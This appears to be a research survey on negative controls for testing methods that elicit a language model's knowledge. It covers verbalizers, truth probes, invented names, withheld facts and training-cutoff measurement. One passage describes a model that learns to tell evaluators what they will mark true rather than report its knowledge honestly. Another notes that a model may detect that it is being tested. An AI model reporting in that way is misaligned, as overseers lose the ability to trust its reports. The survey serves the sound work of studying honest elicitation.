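# Known-unknown controls for methods that elicit what a language model knows

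## What a known-unknown control is and why elicitation needs one

A known-unknown control is a test of methods meant to show what a language model knows. The experimenter applies the method to questions whose answers the model had no opportunity to learn, and counts how often the method indicates that the model knows the answer. If the model had no such opportunity, each of those results is false, and their frequency helps to show how far to trust the method on questions where nobody can say in advance what the model knows. Researchers get such questions by inventing people and places, by asking about events later than the model's training data, or by training one model on a fact and withholding it from another.

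Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this sort in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They invented people with names like Gravos Brixuna and assigned each one a country (Brixuna's is Veloria), a favourite food, a favourite sport and other attributes. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, on biographies of these people, and left another copy untaught. They then gave the untaught copy the words "My name is" followed by an invented name, and passed the numbers it computed internally to the taught copy to put into words. The taught copy named the assigned country 24% of the time with a technique called Patchscopes and 12% of the time with another called LIT. A method that faithfully reported what the untaught copy knew would have scored zero, because that copy had not learned the assigned countries.

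Part of that score may be luck, because each attribute had at most ten possible values, and Patchscopes produces many outputs per question and counts a success if any of them contains the answer. But a verbal report that Brixuna comes from Veloria is false as a description of what the untaught copy knows, whether the reading model remembered the country or guessed it. The percentages also leave out cases in which the reading model named the wrong invented country, which are equally false reports.

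### Models, activations and ways of eliciting knowledge

A language model takes in text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To do this, it transforms the text, layer by layer, into a series of intermediate numerical representations (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026, *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*). These representations are called activations. Developers shape this computation by training the model on a very large body of text. The model's knowledge of the world comes either from that training or from the text it is given.

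*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) defines a model's knowledge as the information it has stored about its training data, abstracted from the form in which that information appeared. Knowing that Paris is the capital means being able to use the fact in other settings, whereas recalling the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France" counts as memorization. The definition leaves aside most philosophical questions about knowledge, but it suits the control because no model can know, in this sense, the birthplace of a person whom an experimenter made up after the model's training ended.

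An elicitation method is any procedure for finding out what a language model knows. The model being studied is called the target model. The simplest method is to ask it a question. A truth probe is a small classifier trained to predict from the target model's activations whether the model treats a statement as true. A verbalizer is a second language model that receives the target model's activations and describes them in words, as the taught copy did in the Brixuna experiment.

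A particular difficulty with verbalizers is that their descriptions come with no measure of confidence, as Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) point out in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*. They studied "activation oracles", their term for language models trained as verbalizers. When they asked four oracles to state their confidence as a number, the number carried no useful signal for any of them. Agreement across twenty sampled answers worked better, but tuning it required five cases whose answers the experimenters already knew.

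Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy that gives feedback only on behaviour can guarantee that a model will report its knowledge honestly, even when the feedback is always correct. The model may instead learn to give the answers its evaluators would mark as true, which can match the honest answers throughout training. The theorem does not rule out training that usually works, but checking whether a given training run worked requires cases where the experimenter already has good grounds for saying what the model knows.

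### Why a correct answer does not settle the matter

The usual way to test a model's knowledge is to ask it a question and mark the answer. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, trace much of this practice to a 2019 paper by Petroni and colleagues, who counted a fact as known if the model correctly filled the blank in a sentence like "The capital of Germany is __". Fierro and colleagues compare the practice with five philosophical definitions of knowledge and find it too lenient. A lucky guess is not knowledge under Crispin Sartwell's definition, because a guess is not a belief, or under Robert Nozick's, because a guess has no justification. For language models, Sartwell's definition requires the model to also accept what follows from the fact and nothing that contradicts it. Nozick's requires some rationale, which could mean tracing the answer back to the training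 data. One right answer doesn't show that a model meets either requirement, since the model may have guessed. For example, a model that has never encountered a particular Mohammad Aziz may still guess from the name that he comes from Pakistan.

A wrong answer isn't reliable evidence of ignorance either. *Inside-Out* (2025) points out that a model generates its answer word by word, and the procedure for choosing each word can produce a wrong answer even when the model gives the full correct answer a higher probability. The paper therefore measures knowledge by whether the model, under a specified scoring method, scores every correct answer above every plausible incorrect one, however the answers are phrased.

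If neither a wrong answer nor an "I don't know" proves ignorance, an experimenter building a control cannot find unknown facts just by asking the model many questions and keeping the ones it fails. Evidence that the model doesn't know a fact has to come from what did and did not go into its training.

### The logic of a negative control

A negative control applies a method where the effect it looks for cannot exist and treats whatever it finds there as error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 example in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time picked out parts of the salmon's brain that predicted the photographs' emotional content, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for their number. The 2025 paper repeats the exercise on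 BERT, an older language model, with random weights, so that it had learned nothing. A simple probe on its activations still sorted film reviews into positive and negative with nontrivial accuracy.

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, trace the idea back to Francis Bacon's "table of absence", a check that a property fails to appear where it should not, and put it into the language of probability. The weight of a convincing result depends on a ratio. In terms of elicitation it reads:

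Pr(method reports the fact, given that the model knows it) ÷ Pr(method reports the fact, given that the model does not)

If a method reports knowledge in 90% of cases where it exists and 5% where it does not, the ratio of the two rates is 18, so a positive report multiplies the odds that the model knows the fact by 18. If the second rate is also 90%, the ratio is 1 and positive reports provide no evidence, however many the researcher collects. The known-unknown control supplies the second rate, and the first comes from a matched known set of questions that have the same form and whose answers the target model demonstrably knows. Kamitani and Shirakawa add that the control has to go through the whole analysis, including selection. A researcher who tries ten prompts and keeps the best one must do the same with the unknown questions.

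In experiments by Li and colleagues, Patchscopes named the right country in 18% of cases and LIT in 20% when the target model had learned the invented people. When the target had not been taught them, the figures were 24% and 12%. The ratios of taught to untaught are about 0.75 and 1.7. These are rough because the verbalizer had not been trained on the people used with the taught target, but had learned the names used with the untaught one. Even so, a report of "Veloria" from either technique would be almost no evidence that the target knew the answer.

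A success rate by itself can hide this. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a set of models, each fine-tuned around a different word, and a verbalizer used to recover that word. The verbalizer seemed to recover "book" and "song" easily, but it also often produced them for models that had learned something else. For models based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions where it was not the trained word.

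### Precedents in epidemiology and psychology

Epidemiologists use negative controls to detect bias in observational studies. Suppose vaccinated people in a study die less often than others. The vaccine may protect them, or healthier people may be more likely to get vaccinated. An analyst can run the same comparison on something the vaccine cannot affect, such as broken bones. If vaccinated people also break fewer bones, the second explanation becomes more likely. Marc Lipsitch and colleagues popularised the term in epidemiology in 2010, and *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) restates their two conditions. The control variable must have no causal link to the exposure or outcome under study, and it must share the sources of bias that affect that exposure or outcome.

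For elicitation, the first condition means that the target model had no way to get the answer. The second, which is easier to neglect, means that the unknown questions must prompt the method to answer just as ordinary ones do. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) pairs 50 questions about fake entities with 50 about real ones, but the fakes are easy to recognise, as in "What is the capital of Norlandia?" A model may decline that question because the name sounds wrong, yet still answer one about an invented town with an ordinary name. The paper's harder set includes fakes whose names don't sound invented. The randomised BERT has the same weakness as a control for elicitation. It certainly doesn't know the answers, but it also lacks the fluency and the habit of answering that lead trained models and verbalizers into error.

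A clean result also doesn't prove that a method is sound. *Negative controls*, a methods article from the same field, warns that opposing biases can cancel out and produce a reassuring null result, and that a control can detect a bias that is irrelevant to the main question. A model that declines to answer nearly everything easily passes a known-unknown control, and only the matched known set shows that the method no longer finds anything.

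Psychologists reached a similar design when they wanted to measure how far people exaggerate what they know. In *The Over-Claiming Technique*, Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) asked people to rate their familiarity with 150 items on a scale from 0, "never heard of it", to 6. One in five items was made up. The physical-science terms, for example, included the invented "cholarine", "ultra-lipid" and "plates of parallax" alongside the real "photon" and "plate tectonics". An earlier survey by Phillips and Clancy (1972) had used only non-existent items. Including real ones let Paulhus and colleagues measure how well someone tells real items from false ones separately from how readily they claim familiarity with anything, which a single count would combine. They also noted that partial knowledge can look like exaggeration, because people who half remember chlorine may claim to know "cholarine"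 while people who have never heard of either may not.

*Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) later gave the questionnaire to GPT and reports that it scored perfectly in the first two sessions, after which the study dropped the measure. This result is weak evidence about over-claiming in general, because some of the false items had been in print for twenty years and GPT's training data could have included text about them.

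### Three kinds of control

| Kind of question | Is there a true answer? | What a substantive reply means | What the claim of ignorance rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented entity | No | It is wrong, whatever its content | The entity's absence from anything the model could have read |
| Event after the training cutoff | Yes, in the world | If correct, a leak or a guess; otherwise an error | The cutoff date, and no access to later text |
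| Withheld fact | Yes, the experimenter assigned it | If correct, a leak or a guess; a sibling model can show that the fact is learnable | Records of what went into each model |

"There is no such place" is a fine reply to a question about an invented entity, but researchers can only infer that the model knows nothing about it. Li and colleagues call it "unlikely" that a model would hold biographies of people who do not exist, which is about as much as anyone can claim without seeing the training data. A made-up name may, for example, belong to a minor character in a game. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) separates invented entities from fictional ones for a related reason. A statement about a character in a novel has no truth value in the real world, yet the novel may be in the model's training data. Without access to that data,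 the paper has to estimate exposure from how the statements were built and how widely the fiction circulates.

The argument that a model does not know about an event is stronger if the event happened after the training cutoff, the date after which nothing entered the training data, as long as that date is right and the event was not predictable. Developers sometimes state the date incorrectly.

Withholding facts from a model can nearly prove that it doesn't know them, but only if the experimenter controls all of its training data. In the Brixuna work, the taught model completed sentences about the invented people's countries with 86% accuracy and the untaught one with 0%. The researchers knew exactly what they had added, but Meta had chosen the text that both copies were trained on earlier. The argument that that text didn't contain the facts relies on how unusual the names are.

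### Whether the model or the method is at fault

A false knowledge report can come from the target model or from the elicitation method. If someone asks a model when an invented town was founded and it gives a year, the model has asserted something it does not know. If a verbalizer produces "Veloria" from the activations of a model that never encountered the word, the method has credited the model with knowledge it lacks, even though the model asserted nothing. Better training of the target model might fix the first error but would not fix the second.

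Truth probes can make the second mistake by design. Most of them classify every statement as true or false, even "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", an example invented by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad. Their probe adds a third class for statements that the model's knowledge neither supports nor contradicts.

The two faults can also occur together. A target model may lean internally towards a made-up answer, which a faithful verbalizer will then report. Asking the target the same questions directly helps to tell these cases apart. The untaught model scored 0%, so the correct countries in the Brixuna experiment are unlikely to have come from the target. The target may still have leaned towards some other country, since the score counted only matches with the assigned one.

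## Inventing people, places and terms the model has never met

An invented name such as Gravos Brixuna is useful in an experiment only if nobody had written about anything by that name before the experiment began. An experimenter who needs hundreds of such names has to generate candidates, discard any that turn out to be real, put the rest into questions, and match those questions with similar ones about real things. Each step can spoil the control. For example, if a name belongs to a real village, an accurate answer looks like a fabrication.

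### Building names letter by letter

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad needed invented cities, countries, drugs, diseases and nouns for the statements that their probe should label neither true nor false. They generated them with a Markov chain, a procedure that builds a word piece by piece and picks each piece at random, with odds that depend only on the piece before it. The odds come from a list of real words. A program cuts every word on the list into overlapping runs of letters, so that "ability" becomes a, ab, bi, il, li, it, ty, y, with marks for the start and end of the word. It then counts which runs follow which:

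P(j comes next, given i) = (number of times j follows i) ÷ (number of times anything follows i)

Suppose the list holds only Mali, Malta and Somalia. The run "al" occurs once in each name, followed by "li" in two of them and "lt" in the third, so after "al" the program picks "li" with probability 2/3 and "lt" with probability 1/3. It starts with S one time in three, and must then continue through "so", "om" and "ma" to "al". If it then picks "lt", it must continue with "ta" and stop, producing "Somalta". This happens one time in nine (1/3 × 1/3). The other eight times, the program returns one of the three countries, "Somali", or "Malia", a seaside town in Crete.

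A longer list gives the chain many more possible outputs, but it can still produce a real name. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used runs of three letters for most kinds of name and two for countries, presumably because with so few countries, longer runs would mostly reproduce real ones. Their output includes the city of Staakess, the drug Alostat and the country of Soldovadago, which contains most of the word "Moldova". They added a word such as "Island" or "Republic of" to about a quarter of the country names and assigned cities to countries at random.

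### Recombining the parts of real names

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) works with larger pieces. It contains 62,411 names for things that do not exist. About 36,900 are terms, which are general expressions (a real example is "nuclear chemistry"), and the rest are entities, which name one particular thing, such as a festival or an election.

To invent terms, a program collects the words in a list of real terms from medicine, science or law. It makes new words by joining the front of one word to the back of another, cutting each at the longest prefix or suffix it recognises, so "enteric" and "macromolecule" give "entermolecule". It adds the new words to the original ones, then takes a real term of up to four words and replaces the first or last half with words from this pool. "Nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry". Because the pool includes the original words, some of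 the resulting terms contain no invented word. One is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is an inflammation of the skin, so a reader can work out what the term would mean if doctors used it.

Entity names usually combine a recurring part, such as "International Music Competition", with a distinctive part, such as "Geneva". Within each category, the program treats two- and three-word sequences above a frequency threshold as recurring patterns, and rarer words and sequences as distinctive parts. It then attaches distinctive parts to patterns at random, next to a preposition or article where there is one. Some of the resulting names, such as "Battle for Wagner", could pass for real events, but others are implausible, such as "Bundesvision Song Contest Twin Peaks".

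### Asking a language model for names

Asking a language model for names is quicker, and the results read more naturally, but models keep producing the same ones. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 language models write 44,782 stories under various instructions. Without measures against repetition, two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same first name 7.3% of the time on average. Elara and Elias were among the most common names.

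Repeated names make a control effectively smaller, because a hundred questions about forty people are not a hundred independent tests. More seriously, a name that models favour has probably appeared in a lot of machine-written text, some of which ends up in training data. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite earlier work that traced one pattern, a character named Elias who appears with a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the training data of a single open model.

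Forbidding the most common names did not help much. The models overused other names instead, and the share of names found in civil registers fell by more than half. Asking for several sets of names at once, keeping a running count of every name already used, and favouring the sets with the least-used names brought the collision rate down to 0.4%. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o write premises for invented events, with a few unusual words and a year in each prompt to encourage variety.

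Neither the letter chain nor the recombination program is biased toward particular names in this way, and both can easily produce thousands of names. But the letter chain's names look stranger, and the recombined terms already carry meaning.

### Removing names that are real

All of these generators sometimes produce something real, and most kinds of thing have no complete list to check against. Software packages are an exception. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark for code-writing models, includes a request to use "serde_ultra", a package that nobody has ever published in the official registry for the programming language Rust. Because the registry lists every package published there, a search can confirm that a name is unused, though somebody could register it later.

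Cities have no such registry. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad looked up each invented city in GeoNames, a large database of place names, and checked its alternative names too. They then searched Google for the names that weren't in GeoNames and dropped any that differed by only one or two letters from a real city in the results. They ran similar checks on the other kinds of name.

| Kind of name | Generated | Left after first check | Left after web search |
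|---|---|---|---|
| City | 500 | 310 | 219 |
| Country | 250 | 238 | 138 |
| Drug | 500 | 315 | 243 |
| Disease | 200 | 181 | 131 |
| Noun | 4,000 | 3,305 | none reported |

More than half of the invented city names failed one check or the other, so an experimenter who skipped the checks would be asking about many places that exist or have names close to real ones. But because the second check removes names that resemble real ones, the remaining names are less realistic than the generator's full output.

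For drugs, the first check introduced a worse difference between the real and invented names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used software that tags chemical names in biomedical text, and kept real drugs only if the software tagged them as chemicals and invented drugs only if it did not. As a result, the tagger alone can separate the real drugs in the dataset from the invented ones without error. A probe could score well on these statements by detecting only how chemical names look, and nothing about what the target model knows.

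Jung and Gonen instead searched for each name in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) from web pages, books, academic papers and other sources. Their search tool finds case-sensitive exact matches, so they searched for four versions of each name (as generated, all capitals, all lowercase, and with each word capitalised) and discarded the name if any version appeared.

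This check is strong for OLMo-7B, which trained on the same version of Dolma. A name with no matches did not occur in its main training text in any of the four forms. For other models, whose training text may be different or secret, Dolma is only a sample of what they might have trained on. Dolma also stops in 2023, so a term coined in 2024 would pass the check.

An exact-match search also misses real things when their names are worded differently. The benchmark's examples of invented natural disasters include "Ava Tropical depression". A storm named Ava did hit Madagascar in January 2018, but nobody writes the name in that order, which would explain why the search found nothing. A model that connected the two and answered "Madagascar" would count as having made something up.

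A web search can catch some of these cases because search engines can match names despite differences in spelling and word order. It also covers recent text, but it takes longer, and somebody has to decide whether each result refers to the same thing. Jung and Gonen suggest it for smaller sets. The two kinds of search make different errors, and a set of a few hundred names is small enough to check with both.

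### How real the names look

Jung and Gonen asked two fluent English speakers to rate a sample of their invented names from 1 to 5 for plausibility and for specificity, meaning whether a name seems to refer to something definite. "Purple vegetable" is their example of a name that doesn't. For comparison, the raters scored 10 rare real terms and 12 rare real entities.

| | Invented | Rare real | p-value |
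|---|---|---|---|
| Terms, plausibility | 3.89 | 3.50 | 0.13 |
| Terms, specificity | 3.06 | 3.25 | 0.77 |
| Entities, plausibility | 3.71 | 4.29 | 0.08 |
| Entities, specificity | 2.64 | 3.62 | 0.02 |

Jung and Gonen conclude that the invented entities are about as plausible as the real ones but less specific. The evidence for the difference in specificity is stronger than the evidence for similar plausibility. The invented entities also scored more than half a point lower on plausibility, and with only a dozen real entities to compare, a true difference of that size could easily fail to reach significance. For the plausibility of terms, the two raters agreed barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement), so that comparison provides little evidence either way.

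Vague invented names are a problem because a model can give a vague, harmless answer from the words alone. If it does this for "Methods in Intelligent Human", it is hard to decide whether it has reported knowledge. Odd names may also reveal to the model that it is being tested, which is a separate problem.

### Putting the names into questions

A question can ask whether something exists or take its existence for granted. Jung and Gonen wrote questions of both kinds, such as "Does the term 'X' actually exist?" and "Where was 'X' discovered?", and found that models often deny that a thing exists but still describe it when asked what it means. Ordinary factual questions take existence for granted, so the control questions for a method meant for ordinary questions should too.

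Each unknown question also needs a matching known question that differs from it as little as possible. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used one template, "The city of [city] is (not) located in [country]", for their true, false and invented statements. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, kept the more varied wording of real questions. They started from Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions, and used the language model Kimi-K3 to find the main named entity in each one and replace it with an invented entity of the same type from FictionalQA. In their example, "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" becomes "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?" The two questions differ only in the title, so any difference in the model's response has to come from the title.

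Itai and colleagues aimed for 1,000 such pairs and kept 767. Automatic rules removed pairs in which the new question differed too much from the old one in length or spelling. Kimi-K3 then checked that the two questions differed only in the entity and that the new entity did not exist. The existence check is weaker than a corpus search because it relies on one language model's knowledge. A title as ordinary as "Starlight Reverie" could easily belong to a self-published novel.

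They also tested whether the matching mattered. They took the average activations of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on the invented questions and subtracted its average activations on the real ones. Adding this difference to the model's activations should make it decline to answer more often, and subtracting it should make it decline less often. They repeated the procedure with unmatched sets, using invented questions straight from FictionalQA and real ones from Natural Questions. The difference from the matched pairs changed the model's behaviour more in both directions, probably because the unmatched sets also differ in topic and style, so their difference reflects those as well as whether the model should answer.

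Even when the wording is identical, real names are more familiar to the target model than invented ones. The real cities in the Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad dataset all have at least 30,000 inhabitants, and half of them are the most populous in the source data, so many probably appear thousands of times in the model's training data. Jung and Gonen compare common real names, which occur at least 500 times in Dolma, with rare ones, which occur no more than 15 times. The rare names are closer in familiarity to invented ones, but the target model may not know them either, which makes them uncertain as a known set. Experimenters can first ask the model about the rare names and keep only those for which it answers correctly.

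### Inventing events with a history

"Where is Staakess?" has no right answer, so an experimenter can't train a second model on the answer to check that the question is answerable. To run that check, the experimenter has to invent facts as well as names.

For *NEOQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 15 separate timelines of invented news, each with ten events in sequence, giving 150 events and 393 named people, organisations, places and other entities. Each event has a date and an outline of 20 to 30 sentences, each with its own details. To help keep the story consistent, GPT-4o receives all earlier events and an updated record of every entity before it writes the next event. In one timeline, a blogger named Selvia Renek questions the sourcing practices of a company called Amber Glaze Delights, and a certification scheme follows.

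The world of the timelines has ordinary physics and common sense. This makes the events believable, but it also allows a language model to retell real events under new names. If the story of Amber Glaze Delights repeated that of a real company, a model could answer questions about it from what it had read about the real one. Glockner and colleagues also compared the names with Wikipedia, but that check would not reveal a retold story.

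To solve this, they had GPT-4o propose several next events that could not all happen, then chose one at random. In the Amber Glaze timeline, one rejected option had the company suspend operations for an internal audit. After several such choices, the whole story is unlikely to match a real one, although a single event may still resemble something in the news.

GPT-4o also wrote the questions. To filter out faulty ones, Glockner and colleagues gave the model only the outline sentences that were supposed to contain each answer, and removed the 42.5% of questions it failed. Three people then checked a sample of 350 remaining test items, and their majority verdict matched the intended answer 94% of the time.

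Glockner and colleagues designed the benchmark to test how well models answer questions from accompanying news articles. Without the articles, the same questions can be used as a known-unknown control, and the articles can then be used to show that the questions are answerable. But inventing an event takes far more work than inventing a name like Staakess, and it creates more chances to include a real fact by accident.

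### Why Sherlock Holmes does not count as invented

Sherlock Holmes is fictional, but a language model's training data contains a great deal about him. If an elicitation method indicates that the target model knows where Holmes lives, the method is right, but a control that included this question among its unknowns would record a false report of knowledge.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, treat fictional and newly invented entities as separate categories. They tested whether training a model on documents about made-up companies and products also makes it believe in unrelated things that don't exist. They used 146 entities: 50 real ones such as Marie Curie and penicillin, 49 from published fiction such as Holmes and the Millennium Falcon, and 47 they invented, such as Orrenhaus Labs and the Brindlemoor. All three groups contain people,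 AI systems, corporations, places and objects. For each entity they asked questions like "Is X real or fictional?" and compared the probabilities the model gave the two answers. Before this training, Llama 3.3 70B gave "real" an average probability of about 8% for a sample of the fictional entities and 21% for a sample of the invented ones.

Llama's greater certainty about Holmes makes sense, because it could use information from its training data to identify him as fictional, whereas for Orrenhaus Labs it had only the name. Qwen3-14B, the other main model in the study, gave both groups about 6%. On that model the question cannot separate knowing that something is fictional from having no information about it, and an experimenter who used "not real" as a sign of ignorance would confuse the two.

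### Discarding names that the model gets wrong

Nutter and colleagues searched the web for their made-up names and found no matches. They then filtered the candidates by the models' own answers. A real entity had to score above 50% for "real" on average, and a fictional or made-up one had to score below. They removed five candidates that failed on Llama 3.3 70B. One was fictional, and the other four were made-up entities that Llama classified as real.

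This removal is reasonable for their purpose. They wanted to measure how far training disturbs a distinction the model could already make, and entities it had already sorted wrongly would blur the measurement. In a known-unknown control, the same step would delete the errors the control is supposed to count. Llama accepted 4 of 51 made-up candidates, or about 8%. After the removal it accepts 0 of 47, and the rate would be zero however many it had accepted at first, because the rule removes every accepted candidate.

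Nutter and colleagues selected the wording of the questions in a similar way, keeping the seven of 15 candidate phrasings that separated real from not-real entities by more than 50 percentage points on both unmodified models. One rejected phrasing, "In truth, X is", produced no separation. An experimenter may well want to avoid such a phrasing, but should choose the wording using one set of invented names and measure the error rate on another.

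Experimenters should drop questions that the model gets wrong only from the matched known set. If an experimenter suspects that Llama accepted an invented name because something real has that name, they can search again and remove the name if they find a match. Otherwise the name should stay in the set, and Llama's answer should count as an error.

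## Choosing events from after the training cutoff

Taking real events from the news is easier than inventing believable ones. A model that finished training in October 2024 could not have learned whom a gunman killed outside a New York hotel that December. The question has a true answer (Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare), so experimenters can confirm that it is answerable by testing a later model. They can also draw the matched known set from issues of the same newspapers published a few years earlier. This method requires knowing when training ended, which a single published date rarely establishes.

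### Why one date is a simplification

Developers train a language model in several phases, and the data for each phase can end at a different date. They start with pretraining, which uses a very large collection of text. Some then continue pretraining on a smaller or newer collection, and most finish by tuning the model on example conversations and human ratings so that it follows instructions. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a published cutoff may cover only pretraining, in which case later ratings from users can let in a little newer information. Developers publish the cutoff to warn users about outdated answers, not to guarantee that the model has seen nothing later.

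Coverage also thins out before the last date in the training data. People go on writing about an event for years, so text gathered in December usually contains much more about the previous winter than about November. Web archives add to the imbalance because each new snapshot contains many old pages. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) examined RedPajama, an open training collection that includes a copy of Wikipedia from 2023. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents they found were versions from before 2023, and most of them came from elsewhere on the web.

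### Declared, self-reported and measured dates

The declared cutoff is the date the developer states. The self-reported cutoff is the date the model gives when asked. The measured cutoff is estimated from how well the model answers dated questions or predicts dated text.

Self-reports are the least reliable, because a model's statements about time depend heavily on its tuning. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) added 200 to every four-digit number in the tuning data of a small model, OLMo 2 1B. When they asked it for the current year, it answered 2223, although its pretraining had not changed. They didn't ask about the cutoff, but a model's stated cutoff probably comes from its tuning in much the same way.

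A model's declared training cutoff may be slightly earlier than its real one. OpenAI's documentation and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o itself both give October 2023 as the model's cutoff. In tests by Paleka and colleagues, the model reported no knowledge of a 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, but it correctly dated the meeting to 15 November when they told it that its cutoff was November 2023. The model may have guessed the day rather than learned it from later training data, since newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October.

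### Measuring a cutoff with dated news

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) measured the training cutoffs of 35 models by asking them about the news. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, grouped each day's items by topic, and used DeepSeek-V3 to turn the stories into about 8,400 questions. People then checked all the questions and kept 1,713, about seven per week of news, whose answers they judged too unpredictable to give before the news came out. The researchers instructed each model to answer briefly, not to speculate, and to write "I don't know" if it did not know.

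DeepSeek-V3 compared each answer with a reference answer and scored it 2 for a full match, 1 for a partial match and 0 for no match. On 500 test questions, its scores agreed well with those of two people (kappas of 0.81 and 0.83). A separate pass flagged refusals and evasive replies.

The last step puts the scores in date order and looks for sudden drops, a technique called changepoint detection. The algorithm, PELT, cuts the sequence into segments so as to minimise

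(sum of the segments' costs) + β × (number of breaks)

A segment has a low error if its scores lie close to their average, and the algorithm adds a penalty β for each break so that it doesn't split the scores at every small fluctuation. Suppose the scores are 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0, and the error is the sum of squared distances from the average. A single segment has an error of 6, while two segments of four have a combined error of 1.5. A break in the middle therefore lowers the total of error and penalty if β is below 4.5. The experimenter doesn't have to set the number of breaks in advance, which suits models whose training had several phases.

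| | Grok-4 (xAI) | Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | August 2025 | May 2025 | August 2025 |
| Declared cutoff | November 2024 | January 2025 | July 2024 |
| Self-reported cutoff | November 2023 | April 2024 | September 2021 |
| Measured breaks | November 2024 and January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 | September 2023 |
| Refusals | 6.5%, rising to 77.0% | 28.7%, then 46.8%, then 95.1% | 5.9%, then 32.2% |

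Grok-4 averaged about 1.7 out of 2 on events until late 2024, which fits xAI's declared cutoff. The cutoff Grok-4 gave in its own answer was a year too early (November 2023 in the paper's text, October in its summary table). An experimenter who relied on that answer would have filled the unknown set with a year of news on which the model scored well.

GPT-OSS-120B's measured training cutoff is ten months earlier than the one OpenAI declared. Its average score was only 0.72 before the break and 0.19 after it. It refused just 32.2% of the later questions, so it attempted most of them and usually got them wrong.

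Claude Sonnet 4's average fell in two steps, from 1.25 to 0.93 and then to 0.05. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its first pretraining may have ended in early 2023 and that Anthropic later added a limited amount of newer text. But the February date is weak evidence about Anthropic's training schedule in particular, because 11 of the 35 models, from nine developers, have their first break on 19 or 26 February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have stopped collecting text in the same fortnight. A source that many of them use may have provided less text from then on, or the questions may have become harder, though harder questions can't be the whole explanation because Grok-4 shows no break there.

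### Why a measured break is not the last exposure

A break in the scores marks the end of what a model reliably knows and will state, but its training data may still include some later text. If OpenAI's data ran to July 2024, the last ten months may have supplied too few documents to raise GPT-OSS-120B's average score by much.

Changepoint detection works on averages, so it can still find a cutoff when a model answers a few later questions correctly. Pęzik and colleagues examined one model that got full marks on 20 of 252 post-cutoff questions, and attributed these to guessing and grading errors. One question is easy to guess, for example, because it asks which of two named tennis players won a semi-final. Twenty correct answers are too few to hide the cutoff, but if the 252 questions were used as a known-unknown control, those 20 would make up 8% of it, and some of the answers may have come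 from training data.

Refusals can hide exposure too. A developer may tune a model to refuse questions about events after its declared cutoff, even if pretraining included some of those events. This especially affects controls on truth probes and verbalizers, because these methods might detect knowledge in the activations that the refusals hide. Refusals don't reliably mark the cutoff either. Almeida and colleagues (2025) tested models on *TiEBe*, a collection of questions about notable events. Most models refused more often on events from 2023 to 2025, around their reported cutoffs, but Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model, also refused unusually often on events from well before its cutoff.

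Older facts can also mask newer ones. Vietnam redrew its administrative map in 2025, and *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests whether models know the new one. Most models that knew about the reform still gave the old answer unless the question mentioned the reform. A cutoff measured by asking about current facts without mentioning the change would therefore be too early.

The known questions should be about events from before the first measured break, and the unknown ones about events from after the last date on which anything could have entered training. Events between those dates should be left out of both sets. Each known question also needs its own check, even if the event happened well before the cutoff. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026), a study of how models handle conflicting evidence, asked five models about events from January 2020 to April 2024, all before their reported cutoffs. Without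 any accompanying text, GPT-5.1 answered 78% correctly and DeepSeek-V3 only 41%. On 1,802 questions about events after the cutoffs, six models still got between 1.3% and 10.0% right.

### The earlier approach: perplexity

Before *LLMLagBench*, Cheng and colleagues had estimated cutoffs without asking any questions. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict:

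perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it))

N is the number of tokens. If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023. For each month, they averaged each model's perplexity on the openings of the pages. They called the month with the lowest average the model's "effective cutoff" for Wikipedia.

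This worked well for models trained on the Pile, an open collection that includes a Wikipedia copy from March 2020 and gives it triple weight. Their perplexity was lowest at about March 2020. For RedPajama models it was lowest in mid-2019, even though their training data included a 2023 Wikipedia copy, because older versions outnumbered it.

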